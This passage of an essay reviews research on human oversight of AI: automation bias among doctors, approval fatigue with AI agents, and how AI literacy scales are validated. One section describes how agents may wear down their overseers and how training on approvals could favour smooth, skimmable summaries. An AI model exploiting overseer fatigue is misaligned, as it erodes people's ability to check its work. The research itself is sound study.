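By contrast, a study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, found that experienced doctors did better in both respects. On its index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI drew people towards wrong diagnoses, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. The experienced doctors were also less likely to stick to their own wrong answers when the AI was right. In these studies, experience protects against wrong suggestions fairly consistently, but sometimes this is partly because experienced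 people are more reluctant to take advice in general.

### Who benefits from AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that experience didn't work as a way for hospitals to choose which radiologists should work with AI. They studied 140 radiologists and 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, with and without seeing the AI's own probabilities. Their error was the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between their estimate and the reference answer, and the benefit of AI was the reduction in that error.

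The benefit of AI varied among radiologists from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. A hospital that knew each radiologist's benefit in advance could have split them into a half that gained 0.47 points on average and a half that lost 0.36. Yu and colleagues tried to predict the benefit from whether a radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest radiology, or had used AI tools before. The group they predicted would benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the group they predicted would benefit less gained 0.09. None of the three factors predicted the benefit on its own either.

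The margin of error on each group's gain was about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The question about AI tools was also a crude measure of AI experience, and every radiologist had some training on the system beforehand. Still, the study doesn't support choosing people by years in the job or familiarity with AI.

A direct measure of skill did no better at predicting who would benefit. Yu and colleagues found that the relationship between radiologists' errors without AI and their gains from it was no longer statistically significant when the two were measured on different sets of cases. Measuring both on the same cases had made radiologists with larger errors appear to gain more. If a radiologist happens to misjudge an X-ray badly without AI, the next reading of that X-ray will probably be better whatever help the radiologist has, so the improvement is wrongly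 credited to AI. Any claim that the weakest readers gain most from AI should therefore be checked by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases.

Radiologists who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI. Average error with AI was about 8 points among those with the smallest unaided errors and about 15 among those with the largest. A hospital choosing an overseer wants the person who will make the fewest mistakes with the system, who may not be the person it helps most. This evidence supports testing how well candidates do the work unaided.

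### Why protection from errors need not mean greater benefit

The mammogram and chest X-ray results look contradictory, but they concern different quantities. Experienced radiologists may lose less from a wrong suggestion and also gain less from a right one, because they would more often have reached the right answer anyway. If a share e of suggestions is wrong, G is the average gain from a right suggestion and L is the average loss from a wrong one, then

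net benefit = (1 − e)G − eL

In an invented example, a novice has a G of 12 percentage points and an L of 40, and an expert has a G of 8 and an L of 4. The figures are chosen so that a wrong suggestion harms the novice ten times as much as the expert.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Novice's net benefit | Expert's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +11.0 points | +7.8 points |
| 10% | +6.8 points | +6.8 points |
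| 30% | −3.6 points | +4.4 points |

When 10% of suggestions are wrong, experience has a very large effect on the harm from errors but makes no difference to the net benefit. The novice benefits more below that error rate, and the expert benefits more above it. Dratsch and colleagues used 40 test mammograms, 30% of which had wrong suggestions, and experience should matter most in that kind of setting.

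In the chest X-ray study, when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 17 points. Readings with accurate predictions outnumbered those with badly wrong ones by about 475 to 1, so a radiologist's overall benefit depended mostly on how they used good predictions. Yu and colleagues did not report whether badly wrong predictions harmed experienced radiologists less, so their study does not contradict the finding that experience helps when the AI is badly wrong.

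Experience could reduce harm for the average radiologist and still be a poor predictor of how much a particular one will gain, because a group average can hide large individual differences. Kahneman and Klein point out that colleagues can often tell an excellent practitioner from a mediocre one with the same years of experience. Individual benefit is also hard to measure, because it is the difference between two scores and chance affects both.

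An employer who wants to guard against rare, serious failures should care more about L than about net benefit, because someone who benefits greatly from a system in normal use may be the wrong person to oversee it when it fails.

### Doctors who abandoned right answers

In a trial from November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a breakdown. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

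Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where all of the AI's advice was wrong. Anyone who always followed the advice would have scored zero in that block, so participants rejected more than half of it, but they would have done better without the AI. Half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly as the advice got worse. In the last block, this group's final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones because they gave up some right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

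This is a problem for the view that overseers mainly need independent grounds for the right answer. These participants had such grounds and had committed to an answer, yet some still deferred to the system. They did worse in the last block (52%) than those who saw the advice first (65%), the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell over the trial, although those answers were no worse. They got no feedback on which answers were right, and Kahneman and Klein consider such feedback necessary for learning. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

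The trial provides little evidence about the effect of seniority. Although the paper calls all 48 participants physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision and 11 were experienced doctors. Schlicker and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adjusting for work experience and self-rated skill, and write that experience did not affect the results. But that adjustment does not test whether accuracy fell less steeply for experienced doctors than for students, and the main paper does not report separate results for the two groups. With only 11 experienced doctors, a comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, so the fall in accuracy there may not be due to the bad advice alone.

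The 96% figure may have contributed to the problem, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it led participants to overestimate the system and doubt themselves. Someone who knew more about AI might have realised that a validation result is no longer a good guide once a system malfunctions, which a course could teach. But this knowledge might not have helped anyone keep a right answer, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

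## The view that attention and working conditions matter more than knowledge

Some participants in the heart-sound trial classified a recording correctly and then changed their answer to match the system's bad advice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described failures like this long before chatbots existed. The overseer knows enough to catch the error but doesn't use that knowledge because they are tired, busy or reassured by the system's months of good performance. If this is the usual problem, an employer can improve oversight more by changing how much people check, and for how long at a stretch, than by choosing people who score well on a test.

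### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits makes human operators worse at the two tasks it leaves them. Designers may automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but they can't automate everything, so the operator still has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. One traditional remedy was to make operators log readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

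Taking over is hard because skills fade. An operator who once ran the plant by hand and has since only monitored it may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that.

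Bainbridge thought knowledge mattered too. She argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators so little practice. But she expected people to understand and remember little of what they learned in a classroom without practical exercises. If she was right, an AI literacy course that consists of slides and a quiz is likely to teach overseers little. Her argument also implies that test scores go out of date. A radiologist who passes a test in January may be a worse overseer by December, because months of overseeing have given them little practice.

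A later assessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The half-hour limit may not apply to someone reading a chatbot's draft, who has plenty to look at, but it is more relevant to someone who spends an afternoon approving a system's routine actions.

### Attention divided between tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Suppose a nurse is preparing drugs while software watches a patient's heart rate. The nurse looks at the drugs because they have to be prepared by hand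 and the software seems to be working. This is a sensible way to divide attention as long as the software doesn't fail.

Complacency affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, but it may not affect both groups equally. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment in which 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, some with an automated diagnosis attached. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, the more expert group, and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

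### Why checking declines before a fault arrives

People may also check less because checking has stopped paying. A check is worth making when

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is faulty, h is the chance that a check would find the fault, L is the loss from missing it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of faults, and each missed fault costs 100 minutes of repairs. Checking then pays only if p is above 1.25%.

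The reviewer has to estimate p from experience. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a fault after n sound outputs in a row at 1/(n + 2). This drops below 1.25% after 79 sound outputs, and a reviewer who follows the rule will then stop checking. That is the right decision if the true fault rate is also below 1.25%, but it means the reviewer stops learning about the system. If an update raises the fault rate to 5%, each check would again be worth four times the effort it takes, and the reviewer won't find out until a missed fault causes visible trouble.

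Working conditions change c, because a deadline makes each minute harder to spare. They also change L as the reviewer experiences it. If a missed fault harms the patient or the customer but not the reviewer, the reviewer has less reason to keep checking.

Knowledge affects the same calculation. A reviewer might have read that such systems get 10% of outputs wrong, and might give that figure as much weight as personal experience with 100 outputs. After n sound outputs, this reviewer would estimate the error rate at 10/(100 + n) and would keep checking until the 701st output. A task expert who knows nothing about the system, but needs only 15 seconds for an equally good check, would stop after 319 sound outputs. In this simple model, both kinds of knowledge delay the decline in checking but do not prevent it.

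People's accounts of their own habits partly fit the model. In interviews and comments for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a chatbot's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant was more likely to verify when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, which is L in the formula. Others checked only answers that seemed strange, which would miss a neatly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), how finely a chatbot displayed its uncertainty also affected how much people verified its answers.

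### Wrong answers to questions about films

People can stop relying on themselves even without a long run of good advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI system, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that it would nearly always get wrong.

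In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments tested whether money would help. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

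| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

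In Study 3 every question came with a reminder of the stakes, and in Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically. Money had no detectable effect on how often people declined in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4 it raised the rate of declining among people with AI by about 6 percentage points, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this.

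People with AI attempted more answers but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they could have reached alone. Since money partly reversed this drop, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". This is close to the human-factors view that people have abilities they don't use.

But the confidence ratings suggest another explanation, that participants overestimated how far they could rely on the system for this kind of question. Under the payment rule, they could expect to gain by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 2, participants with both AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, but only 17% of their answers were correct. If they meant those ratings literally, they answered because they were confident, not because they were unwilling to decline when unsure.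 Someone who knew that language models learn largely from text, and that few people write about the color of a cartoon turtle, might have been less confident. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure AI literacy, and they leave open whether teaching people how and when models fail would lead them to say "I don't know" again.

Participants may also have trusted the model because of their experience with better systems. They never saw the model's name, and when Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three stronger models, those models often answered correctly on every question except the hardest. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which people transferred their trust in one AI system to another.

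The experiments cannot show whether money helped people tell wrong advice from right, because nearly all the advice was wrong. People with money at stake may have done better simply by taking less advice. In Study 3, they asked for it 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 times for the others.

### Effort, explanations and accountability

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They concluded that getting people to verify outputs was the most promising way to reduce automation bias. In one supporting experiment, by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Those who more thoroughly examined the information behind the AI's recommendations made better decisions. Warning participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

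Romeo and Conti take this as evidence that accountability does little. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance, and the payments in their own study improved accuracy somewhat. Telling people that they are responsible may have less effect than giving them something to lose on each answer.

In several of the reviewed experiments, people treated an explanation as a sign that the AI was trustworthy instead of using it to look for mistakes. Complicated explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In an experiment with mazes, however, explanations could reduce over-reliance if they were easy to use and the task was hard. The formula for checking would predict this, because an easy-to-use explanation lowers c.

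Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients with an AI's help. To make some of them think first, the researchers had them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who received ordinary explanations, although they liked the system less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, and neither an AI literacy test nor a radiology exam would measure that trait.

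The review does not rank working conditions above knowledge. Romeo and Conti identify trust and task complexity as the main causes of automation bias, and professional experience as the most important protection against it. They also conclude that AI literacy helps, but from only two studies. One is the job-candidate experiment, which tested a warning, not a literacy score. In the other, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. People with the least background in AI tended to ignore the advice, those with a moderate background relied on it too much, and those with the most relied on it appropriately. If that pattern holds generally, a short course could make a beginner's over-reliance worse. The review also left out preprints and conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject.

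### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents makes this worse. An agent takes actions with tools over several steps, as when a coding assistant edits files and runs programs. Its user has work to finish but must also approve the agent's steps. After repeated requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them.

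Users then take shortcuts. Experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also program less, so they become worse at judging the code when they do read it. Mitchell and colleagues call this "oversight degrades the overseer", and it is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make the next users less careful. The position paper describes this loop as a possibility and includes no experiment that follows overseers of agents for months and counts the errors they catch.

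One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first part of the reply is convincing, but the second is a forecast about how fast people learn, and they support it mostly with people's reports of their own difficulties.

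Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and interfaces that group related actions for review. Two of their other proposals have weaker support. They suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which helped in the ingredient experiment. But in the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants who answered first did worse than those who saw the advice immediately. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether overseers are still paying attention. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors could also just lower people's threshold for rejecting outputs, so an employer who uses them should count wrongly rejected outputs too.

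Just requiring users to confirm the output may achieve little. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 63 people who tried a scientific literature review system with mandatory checkpoints. Afterwards, 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries without additional checking as high.

Knowledge still matters in this view. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people in what kinds of error to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output, which is in effect AI literacy training. They also want organizations to assign oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the output.

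### What knowledge can still explain

Most of the evidence for this view concerns group averages. Marcoccia and colleagues showed that a group with AI did worse than a group without it, but they did not test whether participants who knew more about AI were better at resisting its advice. Poor conditions can make everyone worse at oversight while some people remain better at it than others.

However, working conditions can hide differences in knowledge. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of the faults in the outputs they check and another finds 40%. Both wrongly reject 5% of the sound outputs they check, and both approve anything they don't check.

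| | Checks 90% of outputs | Checks 10% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who knows more | catches 72% of faults (d′ = 2.3) | catches 8% of faults (d′ = 1.2) |
| Reviewer who knows less | catches 36% of faults (d′ = 1.3) | catches 4% of faults (d′ = 0.8) |

When both reviewers have time to check nearly everything, the gap between them is 36 percentage points. When both are rushed, it is 4 points, and a small study would probably miss it. Researchers could then conclude that knowledge doesn't matter, although the first reviewer still catches twice as many faults as the second. The first reviewer's measured d′ also falls by about half, even though they are no less skilled. A low d′ in an experiment may therefore mean that participants couldn't recognize the faults or that they didn't look. To know which, researchers need a record of what participants checked.

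This example assumes that knowledge has no effect on how much people check, and the evidence on that is mixed. The warning in the job-candidate experiment increased checking, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people's literacy about chatbots did not predict whether they verified a chatbot's answers. Greater trust in the chatbot made them less likely to verify. A warning about the system people are using may influence them more than general knowledge they have to remember to apply.

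Yet in the same study, people with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The study's explanation is that literacy affects how well people evaluate what they find, not how often they look. Accuracy on wrong answers alone can't rule out that these people were just more suspicious of the chatbot. But if the explanation is correct, AI literacy should predict error detection best among people who have the time and incentive to check. An experiment that gives participants one task, a quiet room and no deadline would then overstate how much AI literacy helps on a busy ward.

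## What AI literacy scales measure

To test any of these views, researchers need to measure how much each person knows about AI. They usually ask people to rate themselves, for example from 0 to 10 on how well they can judge the pros and cons of using an AI system. Less often, they give people a test with right and wrong answers, such as a multiple-choice question on what a "token" is in a language model (a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit). *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 used self-ratings and three tested what people knew. When the same people have completed both a self-rating scale and a test, the two scores have hardly agreed.

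### How researchers build a scale

*MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presents the Meta AI Literacy Scale, which is based on self-ratings. The researchers wrote statements to match the four headings in Ng and colleagues' review (understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating it, and ethics), and added others on skills such as managing one's emotions while working with AI. They asked 300 German-speaking adults to rate themselves on 68 of these statements.

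Carolus and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of items that people answer similarly, to check whether the answers matched the groups of items they had planned. If people who rate themselves highly on one ethics item also do so on the others, their answers probably have a common cause, which researchers call a factor. The planned groups fitted the answers poorly, so Carolus and colleagues dropped the weakest items and regrouped the rest, leaving 34 items in the final scale.

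Two of the changes matter for oversight. Items on creating AI formed a separate factor, which correlated at only 0.49 with the rest of AI literacy. This supports Long and Magerko's view that people can be AI-literate without being able to build AI. Items on evaluating AI were grouped with those on understanding it, so MAILS has no separate score for the skill closest to oversight. But factor analysis of self-ratings shows how people see themselves, and someone who feels they understand AI may assume they can also judge it. Carolus and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they changed the groups after seeing the data.

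For tests with right answers, researchers often use item response theory, which places people's ability and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, used a version in which a person of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates people above that level from people below it, and c allows for guessing. On a typical question in their test, a is 1.09, b is 0 and c is 0.13. A person of average ability (θ = 0) then has a 57% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 35% for someone one unit below average and 78% for someone one unit above.

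Markus and colleagues built the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) from 282 questions collected from existing tests and online courses. They cut these to 107 by removing duplicates and unclearly worded questions. They then gave the 107 questions to 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51, mostly by discarding questions that distinguished poorly between stronger and weaker test-takers or were too easy to guess. They used the same 514 people's answers to choose the questions and to evaluate the finished test, which tends to make a test look slightly better than it is.

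### Internal consistency

Researchers also report internal consistency, which is how far the items in a scale agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, and researchers generally consider values above 0.7 acceptable. If a scale has k items whose average correlation with each other is r̄, then approximately

α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

Alpha rises with the number of items. AILS, a self-report scale with 12 items, and AICOS, which has 51, both have an alpha of 0.83. Reaching that value takes an average correlation between items of about 0.29 for AILS, but only about 0.09 for AICOS. AILS's higher correlation doesn't make it the better measure of knowledge. Twelve rewordings of "I am good with AI" would have a very high alpha even if none of the people who agreed with them were skilled with AI.

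Alpha also gives a rough estimate of the noise in one person's score, which is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − α). AICOS scores have a standard deviation of about 7.6 questions, so the noise is about 3 questions. Two people would need to differ by about 9 of the 51 questions before an employer could be fairly sure that one knew more than the other. Participants with a university degree averaged only 4 more correct answers than those without (31 versus 27). The test can compare groups well, but it is a crude way to choose between two applicants.

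A scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers compare its scores with other measures. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different things (discriminant validity). Markus and colleagues also report "predictive validity", but their evidence is much weaker than a forecast of behaviour. AICOS scores correlated at 0.42 with scores on a quiz of five technical questions, mostly about computing, which participants took later in the same session. This correlation is unsurprising, because people who know about AI also tend to know about computing, and it doesn't show that high scorers would catch an AI system's mistakes.

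### Seven scales

The table gives the make-up of seven widely cited scales. The first three use self-ratings, and the others are objective tests.

| Scale | Items | People in the main study | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | 12 | 325 | 0.83 |
| SNAIL | 31 | 415 adults who were not AI experts | good, in Lintner's assessment |
| MAILS | 34, or 10 in the short form | 300 adults | 0.77 for the short form |
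| AILIT | 31 | 1,286 university students | 0.82 |
| GLAT | 20 | 355 students | 0.80 |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 adults | 0.83 |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 adults | 0.71 |

People taking the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS) rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. Two of the statements are that they can tell smart devices from ordinary ones and that they can judge what an AI product can and cannot do after using it for a while. Another, which few people would want to deny, is that they always follow ethical principles when using AI. The scale was also internally consistent in later studies, with an alpha of 0.90 among the students in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* and 0.88 among the nurses in *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*.

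In SNAIL, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy, people rate themselves on statements about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Its developers chose the content through a Delphi study, in which experts comment on a list over several rounds until they largely agree. On 14 of the 31 items, more than 15% of people gave themselves the lowest possible score. The scale therefore distinguishes poorly between people who know a little and people who know nothing.

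Only four of the ten items in the short form of MAILS measure AI literacy itself, according to the scoring key in Koch, Carolus and colleagues' *MAILS* (2024). Two concern creating AI, and the other four concern learning about AI, solving problems with it, resisting its influence and handling one's emotions.

AILIT, the oldest of the four objective tests in the table, has 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task. Some questions need only general knowledge, such as where people encounter AI in daily life. Others need technical knowledge, such as the difference between supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. The test took too long for many studies, so researchers later used data from 1,465 students to produce a shorter version, described in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*.

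*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, which is for people who use chatbots and similar tools. The researchers tried 25 multiple-choice questions on 200 students and dropped five that didn't separate high scorers from low scorers well enough. One of the remaining questions is about what to do after reading a chatbot's summary of a research paper. The right answer is to check the summary against the paper, and 72% of the students chose it. Only 27% knew that a language model writes by predicting the next word, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. At least 45% of the students therefore got the first question right and the second wrong, so they didn't need to understand how the model works to know that they should check its summary.

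GLAT is most precise for people slightly below average and least precise for the most knowledgeable. A university could use it to find students who need help, but it would do little to help an employer identify the most knowledgeable of several AI specialists. Some of the answers are also becoming outdated. To get one question right, test-takers must say that a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately because its training data stop at a certain date. Many chatbots now search the web, so someone who knows current products well could reasonably disagree and lose a mark.

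AICOS covers six areas, including generative AI, and some of its questions are as simple as what a prompt is. Its developers also made a 12-question version, AICOS-S, and tested it on a much larger sample, in which the median score was 8. AICOS-S is short, but it has a lower alpha than the other objective tests. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI at work, advises using only the total score because the scores for the six areas are too unreliable.

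### What validation studies rarely test

Lintner assessed the 16 scales with COSMIN, a set of standards medical researchers developed for judging questionnaires. Most had good evidence that their items grouped as intended and that answers to related items were consistent. Researchers can check both with a single set of completed questionnaires.

Far fewer scales had evidence that takes more work to collect. Content validity means that the items are relevant, complete and understandable. To assess this, COSMIN requires researchers to ask both experts and the kind of people who will take the test. Lintner found no adequate evidence of content validity for half of the scales, including SNAIL and MAILS. Only AILS and SNAIL had evidence that people get similar scores when they take the scale twice. Only three scales had evidence of responsiveness, that is, that scores change when people's AI literacy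 changes.

No study had tested whether a translated scale works the same way as the original, or how large a change in one person's score must be to exceed measurement error. If an employee's AILS score rises from 55 to 59 out of 84 after a course, the employer cannot tell from the published research whether the employee learned anything.

Lintner also left out criterion validity, or agreement with an accepted best measure, because no such measure of AI literacy existed. None of the properties in the review requires studying what people do when an AI system gives them a wrong answer, so a scale could do well on all of them and still be useless for choosing overseers. Lintner did the assessments alone and searched the literature only up to June 2024, before GLAT and AICOS appeared. Researchers have since added several objective tests, so self-ratings are less dominant than they were.

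### Whether self-ratings track knowledge

The shortage of objective tests would hardly matter if people could judge their own knowledge of AI accurately. Three studies have compared total scores on MAILS with scores on an objective test. The earliest is in *Meta AI literacy scale* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024), and the other two accompanied AICOS and AICOS-S.

| Objective test | People | Correlation with MAILS |
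|---|---|---|
| AILIT | 120 | 0.21 |
| AICOS | 514 | 0.04 |
| AICOS-S | 2,131 | 0.05 |

Verí combined the three in a meta-analysis in September 2026 and got a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. There were no clear differences between the studies beyond chance, so the result is in effect an average weighted by sample size. If the true figure is 0.055, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. At the top of the interval, the figure would be about 55%.

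The interval includes zero, so there may be no correlation. Verí used a method that accounts for having only three studies. A simpler method gives an interval from 0.018 to 0.092, which excludes zero. The correlation looks weak with either method.

Other reasons for caution are stronger than the width of the interval. All three studies come from one research programme and used MAILS, so they might reveal a weakness of MAILS rather than of self-ratings in general. Verí also found other studies that might have qualified, including one of professionals, but did not finish extracting their figures.

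The largest study also has an unresolved discrepancy between its p-value and its sample size. It reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11 (the chance of a correlation at least that strong if the true one were zero). With 2,131 people, the p-value should be about 0.02. A value of 0.11 would fit a sample of about 1,000, so perhaps only some participants completed both measures, but the paper doesn't say so. Verí kept the full sample size, which gives this study 77% of the weight. Without this study, the estimate rises to 0.107, but the interval then runs from −0.747 to 0.828, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

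The content of MAILS plausibly explains part of why the correlations are low. Its total score combines items about handling emotions around AI with items about knowledge of machine learning, and there is little reason to expect people who are good at the first to know more about the second. Measurement noise does not explain the low correlations. Noise in two scores weakens the correlation between them, but correcting for it by dividing by the square root of the product of their alphas raises the correlation between AICOS and the short form of MAILS only from 0.04 to 0.05.

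Markus and colleagues used MAILS to check that AICOS did not measure mere confidence, because earlier research had found that what people think they know is often unrelated to what they know. They took the correlation of 0.04 between the two scales as support for AICOS. But Carolus, who worked on both scales, had written with colleagues in 2023 that validation was the most important next step for MAILS, and had suggested comparing it with tests. If AICOS does measure knowledge, the low correlation is also evidence against using MAILS for that purpose.

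Objective tests agree with each other much better. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on 12 questions from AILIT and another objective test. With a correlation that strong, whichever of two people scored higher on one measure would also score higher on the other about 70% of the time. The correlation somewhat overstates how well independent tests agree, because Markus and colleagues had adapted about a quarter of the AICOS questions from the same two tests. People who are good at multiple-choice tests would also tend to score higher on both measures. These overlaps still seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.58 and 0.04.

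### Teachers in Taiwan

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on MAILS or the same researchers. In the study, 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan completed a self-rating scale and a multiple-choice test, both based on Ng and colleagues' four headings. In one question, they had to choose the task that called for a high "temperature" setting, which makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for characters in a computer game.

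Zhang and colleagues compared four of teachers' self-rated AI skills with three tested ones. The 12 correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, and the highest was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts. Teachers' ratings of how well they could evaluate AI had a correlation of 0.10 with their tested ability to evaluate what it can do. This comparison is the closest to oversight, although the test used multiple-choice questions.

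These figures are a little higher than the AICOS ones but still low. In a side calculation, Verí averaged them, getting 0.146, and added them to the other three studies, which raised the combined estimate to 0.079. The result is hard to interpret because the average includes comparisons of unlike things, such as self-rated ethics and tested understanding of concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into groups with similar patterns of scores. In one group, 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored low on the test. In another, 59 rated themselves low but scored close to average. These groups add little to the evidence and needn't reflect overconfident and underconfident types of people, because sorting people by two weakly correlated scores produces similar groups. If two scores are unrelated, about a quarter of people will be above average on the first and below average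 on the second, and another quarter will show the reverse.

Of the 186 teachers with some earlier education in AI literacy, 75 fell into a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 teachers without that education. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier learning is associated with more balanced self-assessment, partly because one group without it did badly on both measures. But the results fit at least as well with the idea that courses sometimes raise confidence more than knowledge. We cannot tell which explanation is right, because the researchers did not assign teachers to courses or measure them beforehand.

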